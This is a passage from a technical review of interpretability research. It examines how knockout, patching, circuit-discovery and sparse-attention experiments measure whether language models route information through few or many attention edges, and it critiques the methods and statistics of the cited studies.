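### What to put in place of the information

Even without redistribution, removing information may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. One common method is to set a component's output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect the output to be zero when the component has nothing to contribute. Other common choices are to replace the output with its average over many prompts or, as in activation patching, with the component's output on a different prompt (counterfactual replacement).

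The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose that the three sources of the head with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would add 1, 4 and 0 to the right answer's logit at full weight, and that the second source adds 3 on an average prompt and −1 on a prompt about another subject.

| Intervention on the second source | Calculation | Support for the answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 | 1.80 | |
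| Block the edge | 0.857 × 1 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Set the value to zero | 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Use the average value | 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Use the value from the other prompt | 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) | 0.30 | 1.50 |

The drops differ because the interventions remove different parts of a head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides that output into an average part and a part that depends on the prompt. Setting the output to zero removes both, while replacing it with its average removes only the second. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore treats a large effect from zeroing as evidence only that the model needs the head "under complete removal". The prompt-dependent part is the relevant one for studying how information about Beats Music reaches the answer.

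The choice of replacement also affects real experiments. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) removed 71–95% of the connections between components in models of different sizes. Replacing the removed connections with zeros reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in models with at least 410 million parameters. When averages were used instead, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the models. The circuits also worked slightly better on the kind of input used to find them, but the difference was statistically significant only when the replacements came from other prompts. Cutting a few hundred attention edges is much less drastic, so the choice of replacement probably matters less in most knockouts.

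Gong and colleagues removed heads one at a time in GPT-2 small and tested how well the resulting damage identifies backup heads. A backup head ranked above a non-backup head about 60% of the time when they replaced the removed head's output with zeros, and 75% of the time when they used its average output. Their own method, which also removes the main heads, gave stable rankings with either replacement.

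Counterfactual replacement keeps activations closer to normal, which is why *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers it. But the combination of activations may be abnormal even when each one is normal on its own. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than the one that normally carried the feature.

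Supplying wrong information can also do harm where removing information doesn't. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the values of the first and last action tokens with those from another situation, success fell by 3–7 points, although blocking or zeroing them had done no harm. The same replacement at two other positions lowered success by 25–28 points. This comparison is somewhat uneven because the robot carries out the actions at those two positions but never the last action in the plan. Counterfactual replacement therefore shows that the model uses the information from a route, but not necessarily that it needs the route.

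### Which prompts and which measure

Knockout studies often use only prompts that the model answers correctly. This makes sense for studying successful recall, but it makes it easier to find cases where blocking an edge hurts the model than cases where it helps. The sample includes answers that the model got narrowly right but excludes those it got narrowly wrong. A random disturbance could therefore make some right answers wrong, but it could not correct any because the sample has no wrong answers.

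*Back to the Question* (2026) also studies errors. It tests text-and-image models on questions with distracting pictures, blocks attention to the distractors in the middle layers, and measures what share of the errors caused by the distractors disappears. A similar test for facts could show whether some edges carry a misleading association to the last position.

Many studies, including Geva and colleagues', report the relative change in the answer's probability. A 50% drop may mean a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01. Averages of relative changes are also lopsided, because a probability can't fall by more than 100% but can rise by much more. One prompt on which the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 (+200%) cancels out two on which it falls to zero. Reporting the change in logits and the share of prompts with a different top answer would make results easier to interpret.

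### When blocking makes the answer more likely

In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on puzzles in which the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. For one selected puzzle prompt, they blocked the final position's attention to different parts of the prompt in windows of five layers, and found an effect that changes direction with depth.

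In Qwen3-1.7B, blocking the example pairs in early layers made the right answer more likely, while blocking them after about layer 13 made it less likely. Nishat and colleagues interpret this as the examples changing from competing with the answer to supporting it. Redistribution could also explain the early benefit. The blocked weight moves to the new grid and the instructions, and the model may do better by attending more to them. Either way, blocking a window that covers both ranges of layers could show no overall effect even though the examples matter in each.

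In a second model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, blocking attention to the instructions made the right answer's probability collapse around layers 5–9 but raised it in layers 10–18. The instructions come at the start of the prompt, so blocking them probably removed an attention sink as well.

Nishat and colleagues report the change in the average log probability of the answer's tokens, relative to its normal size:

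$$\Delta_{\%} = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{blocked}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{normal}}}{|\bar{\ell}_{\text{normal}}|} \times 100$$

If the average falls by 0.5, the change is −25% for a model that started at −2 but −500% for a more confident one that started at −0.1. As they point out, this means effect sizes can't be compared between models, though the direction of an effect and the layers where it occurs still can. They present these results as exploratory, and a single selected prompt can't show how common such reversals are.

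### Large effects and null effects

If blocking a set of attention edges has a large effect, the model needs at least one of them under that particular intervention. This doesn't show that those edges are sufficient. Blocking attention to the subject in "Beats Music is owned by" may make the model answer incorrectly, but a model that could attend only to the subject would have no information about which fact the prompt requires.

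It may also be unclear what the model was missing. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that a knockout is "not ecological", and that creating a situation that doesn't arise naturally could by itself change a probability. They think missing information is the more likely cause in their experiments because the effects occur only in particular layers. This argument is reasonable when cuts of the same size elsewhere do little, but less so if the blocked edges lead to an attention sink.

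A null effect is even harder to interpret. The edges may be irrelevant, but the same result could come from redundancy, self-repair, too narrow a window, or helpful and harmful contributions that cancel out. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a much more diffuse pattern of information flow. Knockouts are therefore better at finding routes the model can't replace than at finding all the routes it uses, which biases the evidence toward the sparse-routing view.

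The same heads can also look unimportant in one test and useful in another. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared the heads it selected in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with heads that its selection method had rated close to zero. Removing the selected heads scored 34.6 for damage, while removing the low-rated ones scored 3.8. When the experimenters instead kept only one group at a time, the scores for preserving performance were much closer, at 56.7 for the selected heads and 43.9 for the low-rated ones. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* suggests that redundancy may explain this, or the removal of other heads that normally interfere.

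### Attention weight as evidence

Attention weights are much easier to obtain than knockout results because the model already calculates them. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether they explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace showed in *Attention is not Explanation* that changing the attention weights in text classifiers often had little effect on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this doesn't fully rule out an explanatory role. A model may use one set of weights even if another would lead to the same answer.

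Removing heads is a more direct test. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier transformer, and found that most contributed very little.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, instead tested whether increasing attention helps. They chose function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation), which may help a model keep track of earlier text. They added up to 2 to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. This raised the average attention to function tokens five positions back by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

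The extra attention had little benefit. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama showed no significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama did worse, though in only two runs. OPT improved slightly at distances of 10–30 tokens and got slightly worse at 40–90. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries did less damage than inserting random words. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, the commas lowered the right word's probability by 0.007 and the random words lowered it by 0.029. The random words were also inserted at random places, so position may explain part of the difference.

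Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what the model computes at their positions, not through the attention they receive. This conclusion is too strong, because the result can reach other positions only through attention. Their experiment shows that giving function tokens more attention doesn't help much, but it doesn't show that the model could do without the attention they already receive. They also averaged over all heads and confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens.

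Another of their tests compares attention with retrieval. The average attention weight falls faster with distance in the 1-billion-parameter Llama than in OPT, and Llama is also worse at retrieving a name from 80 tokens back (58.5% against 84.0%). This seems to be what one would expect from the attention weights, though Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite. A better argument against using the weights to predict retrieval is that both models retrieved names more successfully at 80 tokens than at 10, although average attention was lower at 80. Even this isn't conclusive, because the spacing between the facts also changed.

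Sinks alone make average attention a poor measure of importance, but low weights are more informative, because an edge with almost no weight can't deliver much directly unless its value vector is unusually large. Attention weights can therefore help rule out edges, but a high weight is only a reason to test an edge.

### Controls for an edge experiment

A convincing experiment would need most of the following controls:

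- Leave attention sinks open, and repeat the cut with value zeroing to check for effects of redistribution.
- Vary the width of the window, state how many edges each cut removes, and test subsets of heads within any window that has an effect.
- Cut other edges in the same layers for comparison, as Floro and Benedetto did, and match them for number and for how much they normally contribute.
- Replace the information with that from another prompt, and check that the answer moves towards the other prompt's answer and doesn't just become less likely.
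- Choose the edges on one set of prompts and test them on another, including some that the model gets wrong.
- Report changes in logits and in the top answer, with margins of error and a correction for the number of cuts tested. Compare each cut with an uncut run under the same conditions, since Zheng and colleagues found that two runs of the same unaltered robot model disagreed on 7–11% of outcomes.
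- Before treating a null effect as evidence that a route is unused, cut it together with its likely substitutes.

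## Whether a few edges are enough on their own

To test whether a few connections are sufficient, an experimenter keeps only those, disables or overwrites the rest, and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small, keeping only 26 heads for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Even if the test succeeds, the model may normally use several routes at once.

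### Searching for a circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP sublayers. Each node adds its output to the residual stream and can therefore feed any later node, so the graph has an edge from each node to every later one, with separate edges into a head's queries, keys and values. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of these edges.

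One of the test prompts is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC also needs corrupted prompts without the relevant information, for example with a start year that ends in 01. It then works backwards through the model:

1. Start at the output and pick one of the edges that lead into it.
2. Replace what this edge carries with what it carries on the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
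3. Delete the edge for good if the prediction hardly changes. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the other edges into the output, then for the edges into the components that still feed it, and so on back to the first layer.

To judge faithfulness, meaning how closely the reduced model $H$ reproduces the full model $G$, ACDC uses the KL divergence between their predictions:

$$D(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_t p_G(t)\,\log\frac{p_G(t)}{p_H(t)}$$

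Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. ACDC deletes an edge if doing so raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold $\tau$. On the year task, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges (0.2%), and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC may find small circuits partly because it tests one edge at a time against the edges that remain. If two routes are interchangeable, it deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit shows only one route. If many edges each contribute a little, it may delete all of them, because each deletion raises the divergence by less than the threshold τ. A thousand deletions that each raise it by 0.9τ raise it by 900τ in total.

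Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC isn't robust. In one case, its result depended on the order in which it tested the edges. On two tiny models with known circuits, it did poorly with activations from corrupted prompts but found the circuits perfectly with zeros. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), nevertheless credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for IOI and the year task. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues claim only that every head ACDC recovered belongs to the known circuit, not that it recovered every head in the circuit.

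ACDC is also slow because it needs a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching, developed by Syed and colleagues, estimates all the effects together. For an edge from component $j$ to component $i$, the estimate is

$$(\tilde{y}_j - y_j)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

where $y_j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ are the outputs of $j$ on the normal and the corrupted prompt, $x_i$ is the input to $i$, and $L$ is the chosen measure of performance. The experimenter keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. This treats the effect as proportional to the change and ignores which other edges are present. Two interchangeable routes could both score near zero, in which case the circuit would include neither.

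Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead choose all the edges together. They give each edge a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the normal and the corrupted output:

$$x_i = \sum_{j}\left[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\right]$$

Training adjusts only the masks and leaves the model's weights fixed. It pushes as many masks as possible to zero while keeping the predictions close to the full model's. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. On IOI prompts from 30 templates, the resulting circuit was as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the circuits on prompts not used to find them, which earlier studies had not done.

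The largest model tested was CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million component edges. On the task of evaluating expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", circuits with about 0.04% of these edges matched the full model's performance. That is still about 1,550 edges. One circuit was for prompts with worked examples and another was for prompts with instructions, and 62.7% of the edges in the smaller circuit were also in the larger one.

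### Edges between components and edges between tokens

The edges in these circuits are component edges, which join a head or MLP sublayer to a later one and carry information at every token position. Attention edges instead join token positions. If a circuit includes ten heads and the prompt has ten tokens, up to 550 attention edges stay open, however few component edges connect the heads.

The two counts can also differ in the other direction. A single attention edge can deliver the outputs of dozens of components, because the vector at its source is the sum of everything earlier layers have added there. The 68 edges for the year task therefore don't show whether information about "1517" reaches the last position through few attention edges or many.

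### Eight components at the last position

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counts components much smaller than whole heads. Each component is either one neuron of an MLP sublayer or one channel of a head, which is one of the 64 numbers the head computes before applying its output matrix. The main model, which Oskin trained using the GPT-2 small design, has 46,080 components.

Oskin calculates how much each component directly adds to the logit of the predicted token, then counts how many of the largest contributors make up 90% of the total. Since many contributions are negative, the answer depends heavily on how one defines the total:

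| Total | Median number of components needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Positive minus negative contributions | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| All contributions, ignoring their sign | 23,971 |

These medians come from 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%. Oskin prefers the net total because the negative contributions are thinly spread and don't seem to form a competing circuit. But a small net contribution can result from large positive and negative contributions that cancel out. Suppose three components add 4, 3 and 2 to a logit, a thousand others add 0.1 each, and another thousand subtract 0.1 each. The net total is 9, and the top three account for all of it, but without the thousand small positive contributions the total would be −91.

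The experiments in which Oskin removed or kept components are therefore more informative. When Oskin removed the largest contributors in order, the prediction changed after a median of 13 removals. To test sufficiency, Oskin kept a set of components at the last position, set all the others there to zero, and let the kept ones recompute their outputs. A search added the inputs that the kept components were missing until the model produced the original token, then removed any components that weren't needed to produce it. The median set had eight components. Eight random components never produced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so only 7% of the time, apparently because they lacked their usual inputs. In twelve models trained by others, with up to 7 billion parameters, the typical set had between 2 and 16 components.

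This is good evidence that very small sufficient sets exist. But the search uses the right answer, and there are about 5 × 10³² possible sets of eight, so it may find one that the model doesn't normally rely on. The sets also aren't unique. When the search started from random components, the resulting sets shared 31% of their combined members with the original ones, and a fifth of the pairs had no member in common.

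The restriction also applies to only one position, so all earlier positions work normally and may already have gathered the relevant information. Between a quarter and a third of the kept components are attention channels, so a set of eight would contain two or three, each of which can read from every earlier token. When Oskin traced what a prediction draws on back through the whole model, the trace included 1–3% of the model's components, which would be about 460 to 1,380 in a model the size of GPT-2 small.

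### Limiting how many tokens each head can read

Two studies restrict attention edges themselves and leave the model's weights unchanged. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, wanted a cheap way to trace attention in texts that are too long for ordinary methods. For each head, their algorithm divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens and looks for the $k$ source blocks most relevant to each reading block. To avoid comparing every pair of blocks, it narrows the search in stages:

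1. Divide the text into $k$ equal stretches.
2. Split each stretch in half and take one block from each half as a sample. Score the half by the largest dot product between a query in the reading block and a key in the sample.
3. Keep the $k$ halves with the highest scores, and repeat until each is a single block.

The model then runs with attention only to the selected blocks. A further search finds the smallest $k$ that preserves its behaviour.

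This removed 97–99% of token interactions on reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 90–96% on a needle test with Gemma 3 1B. "Preserved" means the restricted model produced two correct tokens in a row, either from its original output or from the needle. That is a lenient standard for a long reasoning trace, though Rosser and colleagues found that a model that passed it usually went on to reproduce the whole output. They also left the first three layers unrestricted, because restricting them does much more damage, so the test does not cover exchanges between tokens in those layers.

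Here too, small percentages can mean fairly large numbers. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the average token can read about 5,000 positions, so keeping 1% would leave it about 50 sources per head. In one needle test with 1,000 tokens, the model succeeded with six source blocks per reading block and failed with three. Six blocks contain 192 tokens, nearly a fifth of the text.

Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference Time Context Sparsity* that language models should stop using dense attention for long texts. They tested 20 existing models, mostly by restricting each head to the tokens with the highest attention scores while the model generated its answer. At "50× sparsity", a head attends to 2% of the text, or about 650 tokens out of 32,000.

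Larger models performed well with sparse attention. On hard retrieval tasks, Qwen2.5-72B stayed within three points of its normal score at 50× sparsity, while Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 to 38. Qwen3.5-27B matched its normal score with only 16 to 32 selected tokens per head, plus 64 sink tokens that were always available. However, this model also has recurrent layers, which the restriction doesn't affect, so some information may have travelled through them.

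Qwen3.5-27B also did nearly as well at 50× sparsity when repairing software over dozens of steps, solving 75.9% of 58 tasks compared with 77.6% normally, a difference of one task. These 58 were the tasks on which every version produced a result that the researchers could evaluate. When they also counted tasks on which a version ran out of steps, the rates were 67.1% at 50× sparsity and 71.4% normally out of 70 tasks, a difference of three.

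The restriction applied only while the models generated text. They read the prompt with full attention, so tokens in the prompt could exchange information through any number of edges before generation began. The results therefore show that a few sources per head can be enough to read out an answer, but not that they are enough for the whole computation.

The smaller models provide some evidence for distributed routing. Selecting only the highest-scoring tokens reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B to 63% of its normal score, but a method that includes random sampling restored nearly all of the score at the same sparsity. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the selection method caused the drop, not sparsity itself. The result could also mean that the model uses the combined contribution of many low-weight tokens, which a random sample can estimate. In that case, a small set of edges is enough because it represents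 a much larger set that the model normally uses.

Joshi and colleagues also argue for sparse attention on mathematical grounds. A head's output is a weighted average of $N$ value vectors, each with $d$ numbers. If $N$ is larger than $d+1$, different weights can give the same output. For example, if the values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give the same average as weights of 0, 1 and 0. A head therefore can't pass on every detail of how it distributed its attention over a long text.

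The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that only a few tokens matter. An average over thousands of tokens can be useful even if it doesn't reveal the individual weights, for example when a model identifies the language of a passage. The same geometry also makes it easier for a few tokens to be sufficient. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of vectors with $d$ numbers is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them. A head in GPT-2 XL, where these vectors have 64 numbers, might read from 1,000 tokens, but 65 of them with suitable weights could reproduce its output exactly. This requires new weights, which ordinary pruning doesn't choose freely, but it shows that a small set of tokens can be sufficient without being the set the model uses.

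### Retraining a model to use fewer edges

The most extreme reduction in attention edges comes from changing the model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues took trained models and continued their training with a penalty on every open edge. They added a gate to each edge that is either open (1) or closed (0):

$$G_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\right), \qquad \text{output} = \left[G \odot \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]V$$

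Here $q_i$ is the query at the reading position and $k_j$ is the key at the source. The function $\sigma$ turns their dot product into the probability that the gate opens. The symbol $\odot$ means that each gate multiplies the corresponding attention weight. An ordinary softmax gives every allowed edge some positive weight, but a closed gate sets that weight to exactly zero.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, but only as long as the model still predicts text well enough:

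$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}\left[|G_{\ell}|\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le L_{\text{target}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|G_\ell|$ for the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, and $L$ for the usual loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token. To enforce the limit, the training objective adds $\lambda(L - L_{\text{target}})$. When the loss is below the target, the multiplier $\lambda$ shrinks and training closes more gates. When the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ grows and prediction takes priority again.

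The reported percentages could refer to all cells of the attention matrix or only to those that the causal mask allows. The edge counts below cover both readings, with the lower figure for allowed cells only:

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per training text | 64 | 512 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
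| Open edges | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Open edges per token, in each head | 0.07–0.14 | 1.1–2.3 |
| Open edges per token, in the whole model | 10–20 | 1,160–2,310 |
| Allowed edges per token before retraining | 4,680 | 262,700 |

At a typical token, most heads in the retrained GPT-2 use no edges, and the whole model uses 10 to 20. The percentage of edges OLMo uses is only twice as large, but this amounts to over a thousand edges per token because OLMo has more heads and longer texts. These figures are averages over ordinary text, and any one fact may use only some of the open edges. The texts are also very short by current standards, so it isn't clear how many edges would remain in a context of 100,000 tokens.

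The sparse models' loss is slightly higher than the originals', though Draye and colleagues describe it as unchanged. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo (lower is better). On the benchmarks tested, the sparse OLMo performed about as well as the original.

Retraining also made task circuits smaller. To find the circuits, Draye and colleagues patched each component or edge on its own, ranked them by effect, and kept only as many of the top-ranked ones as they needed for 90% of the gap between the right and the wrong answer. The retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, which is the source of the claim of "up to 100×" fewer edges. The paper describes these edges both as connections between components and as attention edges, so the edge counts are safer for comparing models than for counting routes between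 tokens.

For copying a letter from an earlier sequence, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. The one exception was the year task, where the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original when Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect over many examples. They suggest that the sparse model uses different circuits for different examples, in which case each answer could rely on few heads even though the task as a whole relies on many.

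### What retraining shows about the original model

These results show that a model can predict text almost as well with very few attention edges, but not that the original model used so few. GPT-2 trained for another 1.2 million steps in which all its weights could change, and Draye and colleagues say that retraining lets a model "reorganise its connectivity".

Their comparisons suggest that the original routing was much more distributed. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the influence of "large" on the answer "small" in the retrained GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. Patching one component at a time can rank interchangeable routes too low, so their method may exaggerate the size of the original circuits. But this ranking error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

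The small transformer mentioned earlier, which adds numbers with diffuse attention, supports the same conclusion. Draye and colleagues separately trained a second one with a penalty on attention edges. It also added correctly, but its attention pattern was easy to read: each digit of the answer attends first to the digits being added and then to the carry, if there is one. The same task can have both a sparse and a diffuse solution, and ordinary training found the diffuse one.

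*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) examines how far a model can adapt to unfamiliar routes. In the main experiment, Aquino-Michaels trained a 31-million-parameter transformer together with gates that scaled its attention weights up or down. Perplexity was 48.73 with learned gates, 49.83 with fixed random gates and 37.32 with no gates. Learning which edges to favour barely helped, apparently because the rest of the model had adapted to whatever gates it was given. Aquino-Michaels calls this adaptation "routing absorption".

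In a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between learned and random gates shrank when the model could adapt. With its attention layers frozen, perplexity was 10.71 with learned gates and 42.26 with random gates. When 8 of its 28 attention layers could change, perplexity was 10.48 with learned gates and 17.40 with random gates. The random gates were no better chosen than before, so the large improvement with them must have come from changes in the model.

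This is another reason not to treat the surviving edges in a retrained model as a map of the original. The parallel with Draye and colleagues' work is imperfect, though. Their gates use the model's own queries and keys. Their models also nearly matched their original loss, while the small model with gates remained much worse than the one without.

Removing edges without letting the model adapt is a fairer test of the original routing. Aquino-Michaels did this too, limiting each head to the 64 sources with the highest weights in texts of 512 tokens. The perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B rose only from 11.52 to 11.57, but that of the small model rose from 37.3 to 46.0. The larger model can therefore predict text well with far fewer edges than it has. However, 64 sources per head is still about 30 to 60 times as many as in the retrained OLMo. Applying the gates from a retrained model to the original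 weights, with no further training, could test for sparser routing.

### Models with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models from scratch on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. An edge here is a single nonzero weight, which connects, for example, one neuron to one number in the residual stream. The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

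They used trained masks to find circuits, much as in Edge Pruning, but removed nodes instead of edges and replaced each removed node's value with its average. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. These smaller circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and removing them severely harmed performance.

The circuit for closing a string has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP sublayer detects the opening quotation mark and records whether it is single or double. One head in a later layer then copies the quote type from the opening mark to the end of the string. This is about as close as anyone has come to a literal one-edge bridge, though the model's training favoured such solutions.

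Another circuit in the same study shows that few weights don't imply few attention edges. To decide whether a list needs one or two closing brackets, a model uses a circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges between them. One of its heads estimates the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, with almost equal attention to every token. It therefore reads through as many attention edges as there are tokens. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by making the list very long, which diluted the average and caused the model to leave out a bracket. The same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they too average over many tokens.

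Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so they aren't a practical replacement. To learn about an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. In a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's representation of the mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect, and they call both results preliminary. The experiment suggests that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in compatible ways, but it doesn't show how many attention edges the ordinary model uses to carry that information.

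## Whether the answer depends on the unit counted

The IOI results for GPT-2 XL showed that routing can look sparse by one count and spread out by another. Three studies from 2026 traced specific information closely enough to compare positions, layers and heads.

### Five heads for a rhyme

*Where's the Plan?* examines how Gemma-3-27B makes the second line of a couplet rhyme with the first. One prompt has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". The researchers ran the model on the same line with "fear" instead of "fright", copied activations at the line break from that run into the original one, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". Replacing the whole residual stream at the line break, in the layer where this worked best, changed the rhyme 63% of the time on average over five such pairs of prompts.

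Replacing the output of any single head at the line break, in layers 27–45, had no measurable effect. The researchers then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word, and replaced the top few together. Replacing one, two or three heads had almost no effect. Replacing five, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme 46% of the time, or 73% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream. In a stricter test, the five heads passed on only what changed when the rhyme word changed. This raised the rate to 57%, or 90% of the full effect, while random sets of heads never changed the rhyme.

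Each head has one edge from the rhyme word to the line break, so this comes close to a bridge of five edges. The figures are rough because there were only five pairs of prompts (the 95% interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%). The patches also show that these heads can transfer a rhyme, but don't establish that Gemma would fail to rhyme without them. In the 13 other models tested, patching the line break had little or no effect.

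Patching a single head may appear to have no effect because the experiment measures finished rhymes. The rhyme changes only if the patched heads outweigh everything that still favors the old one. If the old rhyme leads by 4.5 logits and each of the five heads shifts the balance by 1, patching one to four heads will rarely change the rhyme, but patching all five usually will. Measuring logits instead would show whether each head contributes a little.

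### One pair of positions and no small set of heads

*Deneb-Vritra* reports an information route that is narrow when counted by position and layer but apparently not by head. It studies Laya, a model with 421 million parameters and 28 layers of 16 heads each. Laya is an encoder, so it reads text in both directions and doesn't generate any. Its input is a text, a question and several answer options, each with a marker, a name such as "billing" and a description. Laya computes a score for each option at that option's marker.

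The researchers moved each name to another option's description. A fine-tuned version of Laya then followed the name instead of the description on 66.9% of 320 sampled questions. Blocking each marker's attention to its own option's name reduced this rate to 16.2% in layers 14–17 and to 15.0% in layers 16–19. When the names were in their proper places, blocking hardly changed accuracy (90.0% with layers 14–17 blocked, compared with 90.3% without blocking). Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options in any window of four layers changed how often the model followed the name by at most six percentage points.

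To count heads, the researchers replaced the output of each of the 448 heads with its average, one head at a time. The largest effect on the shortcut was 8.8 points, and the ten most influential heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect. The researchers had predicted that ten heads would account for at least half, and that removing them would lower the shortcut by at least 20 points on kinds of questions not used to select them. The shortcut fell by only eight points, from 75.0% to 66.9%. Nine of the twelve predictions they could score failed, including this one. Removing the top 40 heads lowered the shortcut to 40.6%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered questions to 74.7%.

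However, blocking attention from marker to name cuts only those edges, while removing a head also removes its work at every other position. In 16 of the 20 most influential heads, less than 3% of the marker's attention goes to the name, so these heads probably prepare or process information instead of carrying it from the name to the marker. Layer 16 has only 16 heads, yet blocking the marker-to-name edges in that layer alone lowered the shortcut by 41.2 points, about four fifths of the effect of blocking them in layers 14–17. The shortcut as a whole therefore depends on many heads, but reading the name may depend on fairly few. Blocking these edges in one head at a time, and then in small groups of heads, would test this more directly.

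A route can also be active without determining the answer. In a version of Laya trained with shuffled names, the shortcut rate was 11.2%. Blocking the markers' attention to the descriptions in layers 14–17 raised the rate to 55.9%. Before the block, the name was already reaching the marker, but the description outweighed it.

### Sixteen heads between two tokens

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images and has 1,152 attention heads across 36 layers. Each image shows a row of panels with a letter inside a shape in each panel, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" At the word "star", the model works out which panel is meant. It then has to pass the panel's location to the colon after "Answer", where it produces the letter.

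They ranked the heads by how well each one transferred a location from another run to the colon, then tested the top heads in groups, doubling the group size each time from one head. It took 16 heads, mostly in layers 19–23, to reach their threshold of changing the answer in at least 80% of cases. On new examples, these heads changed the answer in 87.5% of cases. Preventing them from reading the text at the colon left only 7.8% of answers unchanged, compared with 99.8% for random heads from the same layers. The link therefore uses more than one or two heads, but only 1.4% of the model's total. The number 16 is approximate because the group size doubled at each step, and a lower threshold could have given a smaller number.

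Even by position, the link involves more than one pair of tokens. The answer changed in 47.3% of cases when the 16 heads could read the new location only from "star" and in 9.9% when they could read it only from the question mark, compared with 87.5% when they read all the earlier tokens.

At the colon, 32 heads fetch the letter itself by attending to the chosen panel. Blocking these heads' attention to the image left 88.2% of answers correct, because tokens between "star" and the colon had also picked up the letter. Blocking those tokens' attention to the image as well left 2.6% correct. But when only the 32 heads and the word "star" could attend to the image, 95.1% of answers were correct. The 32 heads are therefore sufficient for most answers but not necessary.

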